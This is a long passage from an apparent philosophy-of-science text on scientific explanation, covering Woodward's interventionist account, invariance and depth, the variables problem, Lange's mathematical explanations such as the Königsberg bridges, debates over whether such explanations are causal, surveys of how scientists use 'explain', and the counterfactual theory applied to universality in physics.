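Hempel could accept all of this as a DN explanation. Woodward values it because the same method answers many other questions. Doubling the charge would double the field. If such a wire were bent into a loop with a radius of 0.1 m, the contributions would cancel at the centre, and 0.1 m above the centre they would add up to about 200 volts per metre. Outside a charged sphere, the field would fall to a quarter when the distance doubled, rather than to a half. We also learn what makes no difference to the field, such as whether the wire is copper or iron, or who made it.

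So the condition gives a natural account of relevance, which Hempel's model lacked. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, applies it to the man who takes birth-control pills. The generalisation that men who take the pills don't get pregnant has two readings. One is true but has no implications for men who don't take them. The other implies that a man who stopped taking them might get pregnant, which is false. Either way, the generalisation doesn't correctly identify a change that would have led to a different outcome.

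The 1979 condition mentions laws, variables and derivations but not causes, so it is closer to Mach's functions than to Salmon's causal processes. By 1997 Woodward was assuming that all explanation is causal "in a suitably broad sense", and in 2000 he offered his theory as an account of causal explanation only, leaving open whether there is any other kind. He brought in causes because of the old problem of direction.

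### Too many functions

The pendulum equation can be read backwards to give the length as a function of the period. It then implies that the pendulum would have to be four times as long for its period to double. We can therefore answer as many what-if questions with the backwards derivation as with the forwards one, even though the pendulum's period isn't the reason it is a metre long.

Explanations that use the gas law can fail in the same way. Suppose a rigid 25-litre flask contains one mole of gas, and a hotplate heats it from 300 to 360 kelvin. The law gives a rise in pressure from about 100 to about 120 kilopascals, which is a fair explanation of the new pressure. If we rearrange the law as T = pV/nR, we can also deduce the new temperature from the new pressure, and the temperature that would correspond to any other pressure. But this deduction doesn't explain why the gas is at 360 kelvin,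 since the hotplate caused the rise in temperature.

In the third case, a fall in atmospheric pressure makes the needle of a barometer drop and also brings on a storm. Suppose that in some region this happens without fail, and that storms there have no other cause. Whether there is a storm is then a function of the barometer reading, with no rearranging needed. In a sense, it even seems true that if the reading were rising, there would be no storm, but nobody thinks that barometers explain storms.

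Russell could reply that "because" is one more relic, and that physics does not need the difference between the two directions. This reply would be consistent, but a theory of explanation that adopted it would have to accept that the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole. Hempel's critics rejected his model largely because it had that consequence.

### Interventions

Woodward's solution, which he gave in the 1990s and worked out most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), was to restrict which what-if questions count. We should ask what would happen to Y if an intervention changed X. The full definition of an intervention has four parts. Let X be the variable that is supposed to do the explaining, and Y the variable we want to explain. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

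1. I causes a change in X.
2. While I is acting, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, except those that lie on the route from I through X to Y.

A drug trial shows why we need these conditions. Let X be whether a patient takes the drug and Y whether the patient recovers, and suppose that a coin toss assigns patients to the treatment or control group. The toss must determine who takes the drug, so patients in the control group can't be buying it elsewhere. If patients recover because they feel hopeful about being in the treatment group, the toss has affected recovery by a second route, which violates the third condition. If the healthier patients happen to end up in the treatment group, the trial violates the fourth. The fourth condition has an exception because the drug may work by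 killing a bacterium. The toss is then correlated with another cause of recovery, the bacterium's death, but this is harmless because that death is how the drug works.

For X to explain Y, some intervention on X must change Y, and the generalisation we use must correctly describe the change. To test whether a barometer's reading explains storms, Woodward imagines a random number generator that picks a high or a low reading, and somebody who moves the needle there and nails it in place. The storms come and go as before. Lowering the atmospheric pressure would change the reading, and a storm would follow, but this would not be an intervention on the reading, because the low pressure affects the weather directly.

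The definition also answers Hempel's doubts about the pendulum. Shortening the string is an intervention on the length, and it changes the period. To test whether the period explains the length, we have to change the period without acting directly on the length. We could hold a magnet beneath an iron bob, which makes the pendulum swing faster but doesn't change the string's length. Hempel changes the period by changing the length, so his method isn't an intervention on the period with respect to the length. For the same reason, we can't test whether a shadow explains a flagpole's height by sawing a piece off the pole. We would have to alter the shadow another way, such as with a second lamp, which wouldn't change the pole's height.

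If we keep the flask in a water bath at 360 kelvin and pump in more gas, the pressure rises but the temperature settles back to 360 kelvin, so the pressure doesn't explain the temperature. The gas law doesn't always explain pressures, however. In a cylinder with a weighted sliding piston, the weight fixes the pressure, and heating the gas changes its volume. Nagel was therefore right that the law itself has no direction, since which quantity explains which depends on the apparatus.

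An intervention can also distinguish between sets of equations that fit the same data equally well. Woodward shows this with a pair of abstract systems from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, and two imaginary shops will make the same point. Suppose each shop sets its price P at its own costs C plus half of its rival's price:

P₁ = C₁ + ½P₂
P₂ = C₂ + ½P₁

Solving these equations for the prices gives

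P₁ = (4/3)C₁ + (2/3)C₂
P₂ = (2/3)C₁ + (4/3)C₂

If both shops have costs of £3, both pairs of equations give prices of £6. The two pairs agree for any other costs too, so we can't tell from records of costs and prices which pair describes how the shops behave. Now suppose the landlord forces the first shop to charge £10. If each shop responds to its rival's price, the second will charge £3 + £5 = £8. If each responds only to costs, as in the second pair, the second shop will still charge £6. The same functions fit the data in both cases, but only in the first case does each shop's price depend on its rival's.

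So it isn't enough that variables are functionally related. Adding a condition about interventions fixes this but makes the account causal, since Woodward holds that for X to cause Y is for Y to change under some suitable intervention on X. The length of a pendulum then does cause its period, although Hempel denied it. Like Lewis, Woodward can count the Moon as a cause of the tides without knowing what passes between them. It doesn't matter that nobody can move the Moon. Natural processes can be interventions, and Woodward even allows physically impossible ones, provided there is an answer to what would happen if one occurred.

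The definition of an intervention uses the word "cause", so Woodward can't claim to have defined causation in non-causal terms. He replies that the circle is not vicious. To know that the coin toss was an intervention, we have to know what the toss affects and what else affects recovery, but not whether the drug works. This seems right as a description of how experiments teach us about causes, but it would not have satisfied Hempel, who wanted to explain causation without relying on the notion.

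Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, thinks that Woodward gives up on that aim too soon. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. To find out what would have happened if she had not thrown it, Hall takes the complete physical state of the world at that moment and changes only the part where Suzy is, so that she is standing idle. The laws of physics then determine how the altered state develops, and the window doesn't break. Hall does this without mentioning causes, but he chooses to run the laws forwards in time. If the laws worked equally well in both directions, running them backwards from the altered state would give us a different past as well. His method therefore relies on the direction of time to supply the direction of dependence.

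Saatsi and Pexton point out that what-if questions are enough to explain the contrast between the ravens and the wire, and that we need interventions when we ask why a particular pendulum's period doesn't explain its length. They and some other philosophers would drop the requirement for interventions in certain cases, to allow explanations that cite no causes.

### Invariance

A generalisation can explain only if it would go on holding while we changed the variables in it. Woodward calls this invariance. Hooke's law, for example, relates the force F with which a spring pulls back to the distance x by which we stretch it:

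F = kx

If k is 200 newtons per metre, the spring pulls back with 10 newtons when we stretch it by 5 cm, and with 20 newtons when we stretch it by 10 cm. If we stretch it by a metre, it will probably lose its shape and the law will no longer describe it. Hooke's law is therefore invariant under only some interventions on x, and we can use it to explain the force within that range.

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², holds over a much wider range. It still holds when we change the masses or the distance, from lead balls in a laboratory to planets, though it too fails where gravity is very strong. It also holds when we change things that don't appear in it, such as the colour of the masses or the state of the stock market, but even accidental truths have this second kind of stability. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day were dimes, which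 would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else. To explain why a coin is a dime, this generalization would have to survive an intervention on where coins are. It doesn't, because putting a penny in Clinton's pocket doesn't turn the penny into a dime.

Invariance comes in degrees, while philosophers have usually assumed that a generalisation either is a law or isn't. Allowing for degrees helps with sciences that have few laws or none. Suppose that a plant's height increases by a fixed amount for each extra litre of water and each extra gram of fertiliser, as long as the quantities are modest. Nobody would call this a law of nature, because it fails if we drown the plant or heat it to 1,000°C, and we could never list all the conditions under which it fails. But a gardener can use it to work out what would have happened with more water, and Woodward thinks that is enough to explain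 the plant's height. Mendel's law of segregation can explain in the same way despite its exceptions, and so can the remark about the ink bottle, which implies that the carpet would be clean if you had not knocked the table. Woodward doesn't require every explanation to be a deduction, and his account seems to me to treat Scriven's example better than Hempel's appeal to hidden laws does.

The account also implies that some laws explain nothing. One law says that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. According to Woodward, this doesn't explain why a particular electron is moving slower than light, because the law doesn't relate changes in one variable to changes in another. We can't turn the electron into something other than a material object and see whether it goes faster. I find this conclusion harder to accept than the others. Someone who asks why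 a powerful accelerator never pushes an electron past a certain speed seems to learn something from hearing that nothing with mass can go that fast, even if a full account of how energy and speed are related would be better.

### Deeper explanations

Hempel's model has no place for the idea that one correct explanation can be deeper than another. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that depth is mostly a matter of invariance. One of their examples compares Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's laws. For a stone that falls from a height of h metres in t seconds, Galileo's law is

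h = 4.9t²

A stone dropped from 100 m therefore lands after about 4.5 seconds, if we ignore the air. The law also gives the right answer for 50 m or 200 m, so it explains the time. But the number 4.9 in it depends on the Earth's gravity. On Mars, the same fall would take about 7.3 seconds. And if we dropped the stone from 6,370 km up, a height equal to the Earth's radius, Galileo's law would give about 19 minutes, but the fall would take about 34.5 minutes because gravity is weaker that far from the Earth.

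We can deduce all of these times from Newton's laws. Where Galileo's law has the number 4.9, Newton's laws have variables for the planet's mass and radius, so we can work out what would happen if these were different. The explanation now includes conditions that Galileo's law leaves in the background. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another, because to explain something is to show what it depends on.

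In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo had a similar idea, which Woodward takes up. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, we could find an accurate relation between how far we press the accelerator and how fast the car goes. The relation would be good enough for driving, but it would fail on a hill, in a strong wind or after a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs. Engineering principles would still hold in all these conditions and would explain why the relation had failed.

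Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish depth from unification. Newton's laws apply to more things than Galileo's, but Hitchcock and Woodward care about how *this* stone would behave in other conditions rather than how many other objects obey the same law. The distinction explains why joining laws with "and" doesn't add depth. Mendel's law and Galileo's law together entail Mendel's law, but the combination is no deeper because, as Woodward notes, adding a law about falling bodies doesn't extend the range of interventions under which the law about genes holds.

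Simply counting correct answers is not enough, though. Hitchcock and Woodward describe artificial laws that are right at a few chosen points. A simple one is

h + (h − 100)(h − 50) = 4.9t²

When h is 100 or 50, the extra term is zero and the equation agrees with Galileo's. For a fall of 75 m, it makes t² negative. If we drop the stone from 100 m, the equation gives the right time, and it also gives the time the fall would have taken from 50 m, but it surely doesn't explain anything. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest requiring that a generalisation hold for all values close to the actual ones. They also admit that the deeper of two generalisations can be the less accurate one. A biological theory of plant growth might predict the heights of a gardener's beans less exactly than the gardener's rule of thumb and still explain them better.

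### Which variables?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that taking the variables for granted, as we have so far, hides a serious difficulty. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red than because the target was scarlet. Woodward defends this judgment by requiring explanations to be proportional, meaning roughly that changes in the cause should match changes in the effect. If the alternative to "scarlet" is "not scarlet", the scarlet explanation fails this test, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

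But a variable, in Woodward's theory, is anything that can take at least two values. So we are free to choose any of these:

| Value when the pigeon pecks | Value when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Scarlet target | Cyan target |
| Red target | Target of another colour |
| Red target, food, a tickle under the chin, or electrical stimulation of the brain | None of these |

In each row, changing the cause from one value to the other changes whether the pigeon pecks, so the first row passes the test as well as the second. We could also require the values to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or would not peck. The second row then does better than the first, but the third does better than both. By the same standard, ecologists should explain a shortage of rabbits by saying that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that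 collapsed the warrens, rather than by citing only the rise in the number of foxes.

Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability would not rule out such contrived variables, even though the third row depends on more background conditions than the second. The pigeon needs light to see a red target, for example, and moving air to smell food, but we can write these conditions into the variable ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ..."). The resulting generalisation would be as stable as a law of physics and would cover every possible case, but it would explain almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked.

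Woodward (2018) responded by restating proportionality as the principle that we should prefer the explanation that more fully captures the conditions under which the explanandum varies. The scarlet-or-cyan variable does badly by this standard because it leaves out every other colour. A defender can add that the third row does badly too, because it lumps together things we can change separately. With separate variables for colour, food, tickling and stimulation, we could work out what the pigeon would have done if the target had been green and somebody had tickled it. We would also know that the colour made the difference on this occasion.

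Franklin-Hall considered using separate variables and thought it led to the opposite problem. If we allow whole networks of variables, the most detailed network will always answer the most questions, and we will end up describing the pigeon's nerve cells. Woodward's answer relies on what he calls conditional irrelevance. Given that the target is red, changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks, so the exact shade adds nothing to the explanation. Likewise, given the temperature, volume and amount of a gas, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves the pressure the same.

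This answer works well for shades and molecules, but less well for the nerve cells. Cutting the pigeon's optic nerve would stop it from pecking at a red target, so the state of the nerve matters even when the colour is fixed. Woodward may say that including the nerve would make the explanation deeper, as he and Hitchcock say about the biology of plants. There is also still the worry, which Hall raised in 2006, about what may count as a variable. Hall suggested that each variable should describe the state of a definite part of the world over a definite time, but allowed that this would still leave many acceptable choices. Kitcher had a similar difficulty with shadows and Rotary clubs, and had to assume that we can already tell which predicates are projectable. Woodward, too, seems to need a supply of sensible variables before his theory can be applied.

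## Are there explanations in science that cite no causes?

Woodward left open whether all explanations are causal. Philosophers who think some are not often begin with the example of Königsberg, a Prussian city where seven bridges connected four areas of land: an island in the river, the two banks, and land to the east between two branches of the river. Nobody had managed to take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and in 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out why.

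Five bridges led to the island and three to each of the other areas. A walker who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so each visit uses two bridges. Any area where the walk neither starts nor ends must therefore have an even number of bridges. If the walk ends where it started, that area has an even number too. If it ends somewhere else, the first and last areas both have an odd number. So the walk is possible only if no areas or exactly two have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Euler's theorem applies to any network of bridges. Conversely, if a walker can get from every area to every other, and none or two of the areas are odd, there is such a walk. Removing any one of the seven bridges would have made the walk possible, because it would have left only two odd areas.

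Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, discusses the bridges alongside an even simpler case. A mother has 23 strawberries and three children. Every time she tries to share the strawberries equally without cutting any, she fails because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Lange's next case is the trefoil knot, which you can make by tying an overhand knot in a rope and joining the ends. Nobody has ever untied one without cutting it, because no amount of pulling and twisting can turn it into a plain loop. One way to prove this is to colour a flat drawing of the knot, which has three strands, each running from one place where the rope passes under itself to the next. A drawing passes the test if its strands can be coloured using two or three colours so that the strands at every crossing are either all the same colour or all different. The trefoil passes if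 each strand has its own colour. A plain loop fails because it has only one strand to colour, and moving the rope never changes whether its drawing can pass.

These explanations, which Lange calls distinctively mathematical, seem very different from causal ones, such as that the rope was too hot to touch or that somebody was waiting to shoot anyone who tried to cross a certain bridge. An explanation isn't distinctively mathematical just because it needs mathematics. Woodward's explanation of the electric field around a charged wire needs an integral, but it also needs Coulomb's law, which describes how charges cause fields.

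### Cicadas, sex ratios and orbits

Some North American cicadas live underground for 13 or 17 years and then emerge together. Both numbers are prime, and biologists have proposed that prime cycles help cicadas avoid predators with life cycles of their own. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle would meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time they emerged, whereas cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once every 52 years. Two cycles coincide least often when their lengths share no factor except 1, and a prime number shares no other factor with any smaller number. The philosopher Alan Baker presented this in 2005 as a mathematical explanation of a biological fact.

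Lange thinks the cicada explanation is an ordinary causal one as it stands. The cicadas have prime cycles because their ancestors with such cycles escaped more predators and left more offspring, and the arithmetic only helps describe this history. But if we ask only why cicadas with prime cycles tend to meet periodic predators less often than others do, the answer is mathematical. Lange treats honeycombs the same way. Bees build hexagonal cells because saving wax helped their ancestors survive, but hexagons save wax for a mathematical reason. Thomas Hales proved in 1999 that they divide a surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall.

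Mathematics and natural selection also combine to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, who together have 160 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring each and the females two. A parent can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Genes that lead parents to have more sons will spread until males are no longer scarce, and if females become scarce, the advantage reverses. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, neither has an advantage when their numbers are equal, so the population ends up with equal numbers whatever ratio it started with. The biologist R. A. Fisher made this argument famous in 1930.

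The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that this is not a causal explanation, because it doesn't identify the changes that led to the equal ratio. But Lewis and Strevens both allow causal explanations to leave out the actual sequence of changes, and the pressure that pushes the ratio back towards equality is surely a cause. Few philosophers would now accept Sober's argument.

The stability of the planets' orbits is a stranger case. In three dimensions, the Sun's gravity spreads out over spheres whose area grows with the square of the distance r, so its pull falls off as 1/r². In four dimensions, it would presumably fall off as 1/r³. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest showed in 1917 that planets would then eventually crash into the Sun or escape.

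To see why, suppose something nudges a planet on a circular orbit until it is 10% farther out. The planet now circles more slowly, and the pull needed to keep it on a circle falls as 1/r³, to about 75% of what it was. In three dimensions, the actual pull falls only to about 83%, so it is stronger than needed and brings the planet back. In four dimensions, the actual pull also falls to 75%, so nothing brings the planet back. In five dimensions, it falls to 68% and the planet flies away. The orbits are therefore stable partly because space has three dimensions, and the number of dimensions doesn't push or pull anything. However, the derivation also needs a premise about how gravity spreads, so this explanation is less clearly non-causal than the one about the bridges.

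Lewis's collapsing star, another well-known candidate for a non-causal explanation, rests on a mistake about physics. Skow points out in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* that something does push back against the collapse, and that the star could enter denser states. The exclusion principle doesn't rule these states out, because there are infinitely many states of higher energy for the electrons to occupy. Squeezing the star forces electrons into those higher states, which takes energy, so the star resists squeezing. Physicists call this resistance degeneracy pressure. The collapse stops where this pressure balances gravity, which makes the case a clear example of causal explanation.

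### More necessary than causes

Lange's account starts from the idea that some facts are more necessary than others. It is a law of nature that gravity falls off as 1/r², but we can make sense of a world where it doesn't. Even in that world, 23 would not be divisible by 3. A distinctively mathematical explanation shows that the outcome had to happen, whatever causes and causal laws there might have been. The people of Königsberg never completed the walk because it is impossible in a stronger sense than jumping to the Moon is.

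This revives the modal conception of explanation, which Salmon rejected because it doesn't fit explanations that use probabilities. Lange replies that Salmon's objection shows only that some explanations are of another kind.

Some of the explaining facts can be contingent, such as that Königsberg had seven bridges or that the mother had 23 strawberries. Lange says these facts are part of the task or arrangement we are asking about. If a bridge had collapsed before a walker reached it, the walk would no longer have counted as an attempt to cross the original arrangement. Similarly, in asking about the strawberries, we assume that they don't multiply while somebody hands them out.

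This rule excludes some bad explanations. For example, someone might say that the planets' orbits are roughly elliptical because the distances from each point on an orbit to two fixed points always add up to the same total, and a curve with that property is an ellipse. The second premise is mathematically necessary, but the first is neither more necessary than a causal law nor part of what we mean by a planet's orbit, so the argument doesn't explain the orbits' shape.

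Lange also allows some laws of nature into these explanations. Hang one pendulum from the bob of another, so that both swing in the same plane. There are four positions in which this double pendulum can stay at rest: both parts hang down, both stand upright, or one hangs while the other stands. We can find them by calculating the forces on each bob, and that explanation is causal. But we can also describe every position by two angles, each of which runs round a full circle, and together the pairs of angles form a surface like that of a doughnut. If we now raise or lower each point of the surface according to the pendulum's energy in that position, the resting positions are the low points, the high points and the saddle points (like the top of a mountain pass). On a surface of this kind,

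low points − saddle points + high points = 0

There must be at least one low point and one high point, and therefore at least two saddle points, which makes at least four resting positions. The argument still works if we make the weights uneven or attach springs. It relies on Newton's second law, since the pendulum rests where there is no net force. Lange thinks this law is more necessary than the laws for particular forces, because it would still have held if gravity had fallen off as 1/r³. Anyone who rejects degrees of necessity among laws can still accept the strawberry explanation, which needs no law.

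The number of strawberries counts as a cause of the mother's failure on both Lewis's and Woodward's tests, since she would have succeeded with 24. Lange agrees, but he considers the explanation non-causal because the number explains her failure by helping to make success mathematically impossible, and its being a cause adds nothing to the explanation. Any fact gives some information about causes. If the cat is on the mat, for example, then nothing in the world results from the cat's being off the mat. So an explanation's containing information about causes doesn't show that it explains by means of that information.

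Lange also argues from coincidence. Suppose a thousand people attempt the Königsberg walk and fail, and we describe the exact route each of them takes. We have then given the causal history of every failure, but these histories don't rule out the next person succeeding. They leave out the reason the failures were no coincidence. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) similarly argues that the causal details of the mother's attempt to divide the strawberries are not enough to explain her failure, because she would have failed whatever they were. This is a good reason to think that the mathematics contributes something a list of causes can't. It is a weaker reason to think that the explanation isn't causal, because a causal explanation doesn't have to be a list of causes.

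### Could these explanations be causal after all?

In *Scientific Explanation Beyond Causation* (2017), Reutlinger and Saatsi distinguish three responses to such cases. Reductionists argue that the explanations are really causal. Pluralists accept several kinds of explanation, which need different theories. Monists look for one theory that covers both causal and non-causal explanations. Lange is a pluralist, and in *Because Without Cause* (2016) he classes the mathematical cases as "explanation by constraint", a broader category in which the explaining facts limit what any causes could do.

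Lewis and Skow are reductionists, at least about particular events. Skow widens Lewis's already broad notion of causal information to include what it would have taken for something else to happen instead. If only Huey, Dewey and Louie could have broken a window, it helps a little to learn that Huey didn't throw anything. And if nothing could have prevented an event, Skow thinks this is causal information too, because it tells us that the event would still have happened whichever of its causes we had changed.

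Skow's example is a theorem about spheres. It implies that, as long as temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, two points on exactly opposite sides of the Earth have the same temperature and pressure right now. Skow admits that the theorem doesn't rule out any causal histories, but says it still gives causal information because it shows that nothing could have prevented the event.

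The same reasoning applies to the strawberries. No way of dividing 23 strawberries among three children would have produced equal shares, but one more strawberry, or two fewer, would have made equal shares possible. In Königsberg, no route would have crossed every bridge exactly once, but removing a bridge would have made such a route possible. By Skow's standard, both explanations are causal.

Dellsén (2016), in *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)*, objects that this standard makes Skow's theory too permissive. For example, if we know how barometers work, a low reading narrows down the possible causes of the storm that follows, but it doesn't explain the storm.

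Lange also asks whether the causal information is what explains the outcome. Skow sees the force of a similar objection to another case, but replies that in that case we can't separate the information about causes from the rest. With the strawberries, it seems we can. If 23 spots of light were moving about on a wall, they couldn't form three equal groups either, though they are pseudo-processes in Salmon's sense, like the shadow of a car. Skow could answer that lamps cause the spots, and that the arithmetic limits how anyone can arrange the lamps. But it is odd to count "no cause could have made any difference to this" as information about causes. If it does count, the claim that all explanations are causal becomes easier to defend but much less informative.

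Strevens's answer, from 2018, is more appealing. According to Reutlinger and Saatsi, he argues that the mathematics in such cases helps us to grasp the causes the explanation is about. In Königsberg, each walk is a causal process, and the layout of the bridges limits where it can go. Strevens's kairetic account requires us to remove everything that made no difference to the failure, including the walker's speed, the order of the bridges and the stone they were built of. This leaves a person following a continuous path through a certain layout. Euler's theorem lets us see that the odd numbers were the feature of the layout that mattered, and that no choice of route could make up for them. For the strawberries, the process is moving whole strawberries from one bowl into three others, and we learn from the arithmetic that every such process ends with unequal shares.

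Strevens can therefore answer the argument from coincidence. He would explain a thousand failed walks by one limit that applied to them all, rather than by a thousand routes. Lange would reply that this limit would apply even to things that weren't causal processes. That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the walks we wanted to explain were causal processes.

Which account fits better depends largely on what the question asks. Suppose a dog eats two of the 23 strawberries while the mother is counting, and each child ends up with seven. For Lange, this is no longer the task we asked about. For Strevens, the absence of such interference could be a fairly ordinary causal condition of the original outcome. His account fits the question "Why did the children get unequal shares this afternoon?" at least as well as Lange's does, since someone who asks it may well want to hear that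 nothing interfered with the strawberries. Lange's account is the better fit for "Why can't 23 strawberries be shared equally among three children?", because that question already fixes the number of strawberries.

The philosopher Holly Andersen has argued that causal and mathematical explanations often answer slightly different questions, and so complement each other. If a mother divides 23 strawberries among her three children and they get eight, eight and seven, we can ask why the youngest got seven. The answer might be that the mother served her last. We can also ask why the shares weren't equal, and the answer is that 23 is not divisible by 3. Similarly, a walker in Königsberg might end up on the north bank with one bridge left to cross. Her choices along the way explain why she ended up there and why that particular bridge was left, while Euler's theorem explains why at least one had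 to be left.

Andersen's proposal seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict. It also handles the walker who went home after three bridges because it started to rain. The rain explains why she stopped when she did, but she wouldn't have completed the walk in good weather either. The proposal still leaves open whether the mathematical answer is causal after all. Skow could accept both answers and call them two pieces of causal information. This is hard to believe when the question is why the walk can't be done at all. Skow's theory is only about particular events, and the impossibility of a walk is not an event.

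### What do scientists and scholars call explanations?

The strawberry and bridge examples come from philosophers, and working scientists may not give explanations of this kind. For the doctoral thesis *Explanation in Science*, Overton (2012) used a computer to search a year of research papers from the journal *Science*, 781 papers with about 1.6 million words in all. "Explain" and related words appeared in 45% of the papers. Words related to "cause" appeared in 52%, "model" in 62% and "law" in only 4%. The low figure for "law" is some evidence against the view that scientists usually explain by citing laws, though they may rely on laws without using the word.

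Overton then drew a random sample of 25 sentences that contained "explain", "explains" or "explained", and wrote a short case study of each. The case studies suggested that one thing explains another through some further connection between them, and that causation is only one such connection. Other connections hold between a model and what it models, between a kind of thing and its instances, and between a thing and scientists' measurements of it. Overton sorted both the things that explain and the things they explain into five categories (data, entities, kinds, models and theories), which allows 25 pairings, and found every pairing at least once.

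Overton tested this scheme on 100 random sentences and 25 random abstracts. About a quarter of the sentences contained an explanation, and roughly another quarter argued from evidence to an explanation. Every abstract did one or the other.

These results are not a count of non-causal explanations. When epidemiologists explain a rise in cases with a model, Overton's scheme may classify the connection as modelling even if the model describes only how people infect one another, which is a causal process. Overton also both devised the categories and sorted the sentences, and another reader might have sorted them differently. Still, the thesis makes it hard to maintain that scientists use "explain" only where one particular event causes another.

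Den Boef and van Woudenberg (2025), in *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities*, looked for non-causal explanations in 40 introductory textbooks, ten each from archaeology, history, linguistics and literary studies. They chose the books mostly by citation count and searched them for "explain" and its variants. They then applied four tests to the explanations they found: an effect doesn't cause its own cause, it doesn't come before its cause, the two are distinct, and the connection between them could have failed to hold. An explanation that fails any of these tests is not causal.

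The clearest cases they found come from linguistics. "The mother of the boy and the girl will arrive soon" is ambiguous because it has two possible grammatical structures. On one, the boy's mother and the girl will arrive, and on the other, the mother of both children will. The structures don't come before the ambiguity and bring it about, so this explanation fails the test that causes precede their effects. It also doesn't seem to contain any information about causal history, even by Skow's generous standard, although a linguist could separately explain what caused English to have such a grammar.

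Their other cases are less convincing. They count explanations of actions by people's intentions as non-causal, since they see an intention as part of the action and not distinct from it. But many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, think that intentions are causes. Another textbook explains the success of a group of French historians partly by the intelligence of their writing. Den Boef and van Woudenberg consider such explanations non-causal because they appeal to values, but admit that they pass all four tests. This one sounds causal, since the obvious reading is that people bought and admired the books because they were well written. The survey also includes no estimate of how common any of these explanations are, and no discussion of whether they could be reduced to causal ones.

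How people use the word "explanation" can show that a theory of explanation has left something out. If linguists regularly explain ambiguity by grammar, anyone whose theory excludes such explanations needs a good reason for excluding them. But people also call things explanations that aren't. Statisticians say that one variable "explains" part of the variation in another when they may mean only that the two are correlated, as barometer readings are with the weather.

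## Can counterfactual dependence explain without causation?

Hempel thought that both causal and non-causal explanations show that the explanandum was to be expected. Someone who rejects this model but still thinks arithmetic explains why a mother failed to share her strawberries evenly must either find something else that causal and non-causal explanations have in common or give up on a single theory of explanation.

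Woodward suggested in 2003, without developing the idea, that causal and non-causal explanations may both answer what-if questions, but that only causal ones answer questions about what would happen under an intervention. The strawberry example fits this well. We know that the mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, whether or not the number of strawberries caused her failure. According to the counterfactual theory of explanation, all explanations explain by providing information of this sort.

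### Three conditions

Reutlinger (2017), in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, states the theory exactly. The explanans consists of generalisations and of statements about particular circumstances. Together they explain a fact E if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. Truth: the generalisations, the statements about circumstances and the statement of E are at least approximately true.
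2. Implication: the generalisations and circumstances together entail E, or give it a probability.
3. Dependency: the generalisations support at least one counterfactual of the form "if the circumstances had been different in this way, E (or its probability) would have been different too".

The implication condition keeps Hempel's requirement that an explanation entail the outcome or make it probable, but the probability no longer has to be high. A patient's syphilis can therefore explain his paresis, even though most people with syphilis never develop it. The dependency condition adds a test of relevance, which Hempel's model lacked. The generalisation that all hexed salt dissolves doesn't tell us what the salt would have done if it hadn't been hexed, so the hex doesn't explain why it dissolved.

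In Königsberg, the generalisation is Euler's theorem and the circumstances are that the four areas had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. Together these entail that nobody completed the walk. The outcome also depends on the number of bridges in each area. If one of the two bridges between the island and the north bank were removed, the numbers would be 4, 2, 3 and 3. A walker could then cross each of the six remaining bridges once by going from the south bank to the island, the north bank, the eastern area, the island, the south bank and finally the eastern area. Removing any other bridge would also make the walk possible, since every bridge joins two areas with an odd number of bridges and its removal makes both numbers even.

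Lange treats the arrangement of the bridges as a fixed part of the task, whereas Reutlinger's explanation requires varying it. For Reutlinger, the theorem explains why the walk was impossible by showing what that impossibility depended on.

### Why magnets and fluids behave alike

Bridges and strawberries are toy examples, so the theory also needs to fit some serious physics. A magnet weakens as we heat it, and at a certain temperature, its critical point, the magnetism disappears. Water in a strong sealed vessel does something similar. As it heats up, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at about 374°C there is no difference between them. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the disappearing quantity m follows the rule

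m ∝ (Tc − T)^β

For fluids, and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, β is about 0.33. Halving the distance to the critical temperature therefore reduces both the magnetism and the difference in density to about 80% of their previous values. This agreement, which physicists call universality, is surprising because the forces between atoms in a magnet are very different from those between water molecules.

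Physicists use a method called renormalisation to explain why the magnet and the fluid have the same β. They model the magnet as a three-dimensional grid of arrows, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. They group the arrows into blocks of 27, replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of them do, and calculate how strongly the new arrows affect one another. They then repeat this on each new grid. Most details of the original forces matter less after each step. A detail whose effect halves each time has about a thousandth of its original effect after ten steps. For a fluid, physicists replace the up and down arrows with small cells that are either crowded or nearly empty. At their critical points, both systems approach the same pattern, which fixes β. The features that still matter are mainly the number of dimensions and the number of directions in which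 an arrow can point.

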